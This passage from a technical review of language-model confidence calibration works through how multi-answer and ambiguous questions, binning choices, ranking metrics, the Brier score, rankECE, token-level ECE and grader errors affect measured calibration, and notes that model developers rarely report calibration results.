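Questions with several right answers are a more serious difficulty. Asked to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", a well-informed model might say "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half, giving it a confidence of .5 in each. The theory compares the model with one reference answer per question, so if the references are also evenly split, .5 is perfectly calibrated. But if the grader accepts either faction, .5 is far too low, because the model is always right.

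In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), including survey co-author Preslav Nakov, measured how much this matters. They built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several, and one that lacks a necessary detail. They tested 16 methods on five instruction-tuned models and scored each method on how well it picks out bad answers to discard, where 1 matches a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. The mixed column combines single-answer and ambiguous questions.

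| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer and ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | .589 | .429 | .444 |
| Probability of the answer | .580 | .417 | .438 |
| Stated confidence | .611 | .262 | .422 |

All 16 methods did worse on questions with several right answers and on ambiguous questions, for opposite reasons. Several right answers make uncertainty look too high, because if N answers are equally good, each gets only 1/N of the probability. Ambiguous questions make it look too low. The models almost never asked what the user meant and instead answered consistently from one reading, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Grouping answers by meaning solves neither problem, since the different right answers differ in meaning and the answers to an ambiguous question often agree.

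This study shows that Nakkiran and colleagues' choice of question sets with one accepted answer per question matters a great deal. It does not directly contradict their findings on the calibration of base models, because it tests ranking in tuned models.

Long answers are even harder to calibrate. A biography with ten claims doesn't belong to a single class of meaning, and two samples may agree on eight claims and differ on two. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole text has about a 35% chance of being error-free. Even if that figure is accurate, a reader can't use it to decide which claim to check. Geng and colleagues suggest estimating confidence for parts of a long answer instead of the whole.

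### The two missing inputs

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that the formulas for measuring the calibration of class labels also work for free text, because they need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether it is correct. In many tasks, correctness can already be judged by exact matching, software tests or checking the final result in mathematics. For open-ended writing, researchers have yet to agree on either input. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard grouping answers by meaning as a starting point.

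Their account fits the evidence well, but it should add that the two inputs must refer to the same event. The Civil War example has both inputs, but the .5 is the chance that the model says "Royalists", while the grader judges whether that answer is acceptable. A model could instead state how likely its answer is to be acceptable. However, of all 16 methods, stated confidence had the largest drop in performance on questions with several right answers, though it remained competitive for GPT-4.1, the only proprietary model tested.

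Another approach, used in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), is to list the possible meanings beforehand, track any probability that falls outside the list, and calibrate the rest against known targets. On professional texts, the resulting probabilities were more accurate than those the same model wrote out when asked. Before this calibration, the entropy over words was almost unrelated to the entropy over meanings. The method restores the closed list of answers that a classifier has, so it suits questions whose possible answers someone can list in advance, which is seldom possible for an essay or a biography.

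## Which metrics show that a confidence score can be trusted

Equation 2 asks what fraction of the answers with a score of exactly q are right. Scores can take any value, so a test may contain only one answer at a given q, and researchers group answers with similar scores instead. The usual metric, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N answers into groups called bins. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B by its size:

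ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives four answers a confidence of .95, and three of them are right. It gives four more .75, and all four are right. The last two get .55, and one is right. With a separate bin for each score:

ECE = .4 × |.75 − .95| + .4 × |1 − .75| + .2 × |.50 − .55| = .19

If the answers at .95 and .75 share a bin, the bin's average confidence is .85 and its accuracy is .875, so the ECE falls to .8 × .025 + .2 × .05 = .03. It falls because the model's overconfidence at .95 and underconfidence at .75 offset each other, not because the model has improved.

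Geng and colleagues acknowledge that ECE is sensitive to bin width, and they name three variants without explaining them. Static calibration error and classwise ECE have nearly the same formula. Both check the probability of every label and average over the labels, whereas ordinary ECE checks only the label the model chose. Adaptive calibration error also checks every label, but it puts the same number of predictions in each bin so that no bin has only two or three. Free-text answers graded right or wrong have no set of labels to check, so only the bins with equal numbers of predictions can be used for them. With two bins of five, the ten answers above have an ECE of .12, the third value from the same data.

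### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows the bins separately, so errors in opposite directions stay visible. It normally plots each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the model is overconfident at .95, where only 75% of the answers were right, so that point lies below the diagonal. It is underconfident at .75, where all four answers were right, so that point lies above the diagonal.

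The survey's first version, *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration*, puts confidence on the horizontal axis but wrongly says that points above the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The published version repeats the claim without naming the axes, saying only that the diagram plots predicted probabilities "against observed frequencies". The claim would be correct if confidence were on the vertical axis, but most papers put it on the horizontal axis. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the standard reading, with overconfidence below the diagonal.

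### Ranking metrics and the Brier score

AUROC measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, which the survey calls relative confidence. It compares the score of every right answer with that of every wrong one. Eight of the ten answers are right and two are wrong, which makes 16 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in seven pairs, the two tie in four, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 9/16, or .56, barely better than the .50 expected from random scores.

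The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy as a program discards its least confident answers first. Here, accuracy starts at .80, rises to .875 after the program discards the two answers with .55 confidence, and drops to .75 after it also discards those with .75 confidence. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all possible stopping points. In this example it is .80, the same as for discarding answers at random, while a perfect ordering would reach .97.

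The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The ten answers have a Brier score of .167, and lower is better. The first version of the survey lists this metric, but the published version leaves it out. That is unfortunate, because it is the only main metric here that responds to both the confidence values and their order.

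The table compares the original scores with three alternatives for the same ten answers: a constant .80, lower scores in the same order, and scores equal to each group's actual accuracy.

| Scores given to the three groups | ECE | AUROC | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95, .75, .55 | .19 | .56 | .80 | .167 |
| .80, .80, .80 | 0 | .50 | .80 | .160 |
| .30, .20, .10 | .58 | .56 | .80 | .494 |
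| .75, 1.00, .50 | 0 | .81 | .93 | .125 |

ECE is easy to interpret, since .19 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 19 percentage points on average. But a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence gets a perfect ECE of 0, as Model B would have with its scores of .50. AUROC penalizes this constant guess, but it is the same for the first and third rows, even though the model in the third row gives a confidence of only .20 to a group that is always right.

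The Brier score combines the two qualities. For the original scores, it is the sum of .0415, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and .125, which remains because two of the groups contain both right and wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense favour it over ECE in one respect, because on average only the true probabilities minimise it. However, a less informative set of scores can have a lower Brier score. The constant guess gets .160, compared with .167 for the original scores, because it has no calibration error.

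The better metric depends on what someone wants to do with the scores. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain the case for calibration using the decision to carry an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of .1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of .9, the best rule is to take it whenever the chance of rain is at least .1. With calibrated forecasts, no other rule based only on the forecast does better, even if the forecasts are crude.

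They also describe a measure of how much a person loses by trusting miscalibrated scores, in the worst case over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. An ECE of .19 therefore allows a loss anywhere from .04 to .38, so even a correctly measured ECE indicates only roughly how much harm the miscalibration could do.

A program that sends the least certain tenth of its answers to a human needs only the order of the confidence scores to select them. AUROC evaluates that order, so it is useful here, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful in deployment because it ignores the scores' values. Those values matter when the program has to account for how harmful a mistake would be.

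### How well a test can estimate ECE

Even the exact ECE, with no bins, can jump after a tiny change in the scores. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common questions, one that a model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong. If both answers have a confidence of .5, the ECE is 0. If the scores are .501 for the right answer and .499 for the wrong one, the ECE is .499. Bins don't solve the problem. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both scores fall in the middle bin and the errors cancel, so the measured error is 0. With an even number, a boundary at .5 separates the scores, and the measured error is .499.

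Gopalan and Hu recommend measures that change gradually, such as smooth calibration error, which stays close to 0 in this example. They add that no known measure meets all four of their requirements: supporting good decisions, being efficient to estimate, being stable under small changes, and extending beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a limit on how accurately the squared version of ECE (.0415 in the example above) can be estimated. When scores can take any value in a range around .5, every estimation formula has some pattern of right and wrong answers on which its average result is off by at least .125, however many answers it uses. This is because accuracy could in principle jump up and down between scores that are arbitrarily close, and a finite test can't rule that out. In practice accuracy probably changes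 more smoothly, so the result mainly shows that every estimate of ECE relies on some assumption of this kind.

Wide bins can hide gaps that cancel, as they did with the ten answers, while narrow bins contain so few answers that chance alone produces gaps. Chatterjee and Barber calculate the effect of chance for a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 100 answers in ten bins, their formula gives an average squared ECE of .017 instead of 0, the same as a constant gap of 13 percentage points would produce. With 10,000 answers, the equivalent gap falls to 1.3 points.

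Their alternative, rankECE, needs no choice of bins. It sorts the n answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies the results for each pair of neighbours, and divides the total by n:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (outcomeᵢ − confidenceᵢ) × (outcomeᵢ₊₁ − confidenceᵢ₊₁)

Answers with nearly the same confidence should have nearly the same true gap between accuracy and confidence, but chance affects each answer independently. Suppose answers with a confidence of .70 are right half the time. The squared difference between outcome and confidence for a single answer averages .29, most of which is due to chance. Multiplying the differences for two separate answers gives an average of (−.20) × (−.20) = .04, which is exactly the squared gap.

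Chatterjee and Barber proved that the expected value of rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE and, for tests with at least four answers, is zero only when calibration is perfect. They tested rankECE on simulated data and on four ready-made classifiers that label Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. For Amazon, they drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, with 100 samples at each size, and compared the average result with an estimate from 50,000 reviews. RankECE came closer to that estimate than binning did. Using ten bins worked well for two classifiers but was unreliable for the other two, while using one bin for every 20 reviews consistently overstated the error.

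These comparisons use averages over 100 samples, but a researcher usually has only one, and a single rankECE result can be noisy. According to their theorem, its typical random error with 1,000 answers is about .006 for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores are evenly spread. That is more than twice the .0025 by which 15 bins would overstate the squared error. The method looks most useful for large tests where nobody knows how many bins are enough.

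None of the experiments involved free text, where confidence scores often repeat. A model that states its confidence tends to choose round numbers, and agreement among 50 samples can take only 51 values. If there are enough answers at each value, a researcher can compute the accuracy at that value directly, as in the three-bin example.

### Token-level calibration

Geng and colleagues also give a version of ECE for individual tokens. At each position in a reference text, the model's most likely next token has a probability P. Let C be 1 if that token matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. With L tokens in total:

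token-level ECE = (1/L) × Σ over bins of |Σ within the bin of (C − P)|

Scoring each token against a reference text supplies thousands of cases from a modest set of texts, without anyone having to judge whether a whole sentence is true. But it measures whether the model predicts the reference's wording. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris is the capital" and the model gives "The" a probability of .6 and "Paris" .3. The first token counts as an error made with 60% confidence, even if the model would have continued with "capital is Paris". If 60% of the references for such questions began with "The", the model would be perfectly calibrated at that position, whether or not it would have named the right capital.

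Using the metric is easier to justify in machine translation, where it originated, because the model's task there is to produce text close to a reference. It is a poor measure of whether a chatbot's answers are true.

The survey notes another limitation in that the formula uses only the most likely token. Weighted ECE, from a 2019 paper by Kumar and Sarawagi, also includes the less likely tokens, weighted by their probability. In the example, it would also count the .3 for "Paris". A token still counts as correct only if it matches the reference wording.

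### When the grader distorts the result

All the metrics for complete answers require each answer to be judged right or wrong, and for free text a program usually does this. The survey's section on metrics mentions grading correctness by degrees, but it doesn't discuss how a grader's mistakes affect the results. For example, a model that has a confidence of .80 in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If the grader is too strict and rejects a quarter of the right answers, the measured accuracy will be 60%, and the model will appear to have an ECE of .20.

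For ranking metrics, it matters which answers the grader gets wrong. Random mistakes pull every method's AUROC towards .50, which makes good methods look worse but doesn't favour one over another. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this effect, by which a grader that is wrong at random 10% of the time turns an AUROC of .80 into .74. The calculation works best when right and wrong answers are about equally common. If the mistakes depend on something that also affects the confidence score, some methods gain an unfair advantage.

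Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that answer length can make a confidence score look more reliable than it is. ROUGE-L, a common correctness function, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the shared word makes up all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer. The usual F1 form of ROUGE-L combines these two shares into a score of .29. Many studies require at least .50, so they would count this answer as wrong. The probability of the whole string also falls with length. A method that uses this probability as its confidence score will therefore give low confidence to the same long answers that ROUGE-L scores as wrong, and will appear to detect errors even when those answers are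 correct.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods on four question sets with four models, changing only the function that scores whether an answer is correct. They used seven of these correctness functions, including word overlap, similarity scores from neural networks, and other language models as judges. The ranking of the methods changed with the function. As a check, they included answer length as a confidence score. It was competitive under the word-overlap and similarity functions but came last when language models judged the answers.

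Four people also graded each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed with them best, followed by a form of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the reference appears in the answer. Some functions showed no agreement with the human graders at the cut-offs earlier studies used. Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges if researchers first check them against people. They warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the confidence method, since its mistakes could inflate the score.

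This matters for the evidence behind the survey, because Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE to test semantic entropy. The length problem probably affects their TriviaQA result less than other results, since nearly all the answers in that dataset are short.

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the function that favours a particular method. They counted how often each of 14 methods placed in the top three, using the average over several language-model judges as the baseline. Perplexity, the inverse of the length-corrected probability described earlier, placed in the top three 12.5% of the time under the baseline and 44.4% of the time with a favourable function.

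| Method | Average of judges | Favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | .125 | .444 |
| Lowest token probability | .125 | .500 |
| Answer length | .312 | .562 |
| Semantic entropy | .125 | .333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-corrected | .562 | .667 |

The experiment shows what is possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it. In the baseline column, answer length reached the top three almost a third of the time even with language-model judges, whereas it came last in Santilli and colleagues' averages. Long answers may really indicate errors on some question sets, or the judges may have a length bias. Either way, using a language model as the judge doesn't settle the matter.

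Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating the AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's score could reach .04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it. Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest using tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code and mathematics.

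### What developers and testers report

Companies that release models rarely publish any of these metrics. In a September 2026 paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3. All the reports included results on many tests of ability and safety, but none included calibration, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had. They checked one recent release per family and call the review an illustration that may have missed isolated cases. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and peer reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method.

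The closest widely circulated figure is the "hallucination rate" from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in autumn 2026, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

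These hallucination rates don't measure calibration, because the test records no confidence scores. Each rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. A model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and never declines therefore has a rate of 100%, even though it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 60%. The rate also doesn't show how often a model is wrong overall. A model with 90 right answers, five wrong ones and five refusals has a rate of 50%, and so does a model with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 refusals.

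The company's net score for the same test rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones by the same amount and gives refusals zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model that followed this rule would answer questions when it was 60% confident, and the four in ten it got wrong would add to its hallucination rate.
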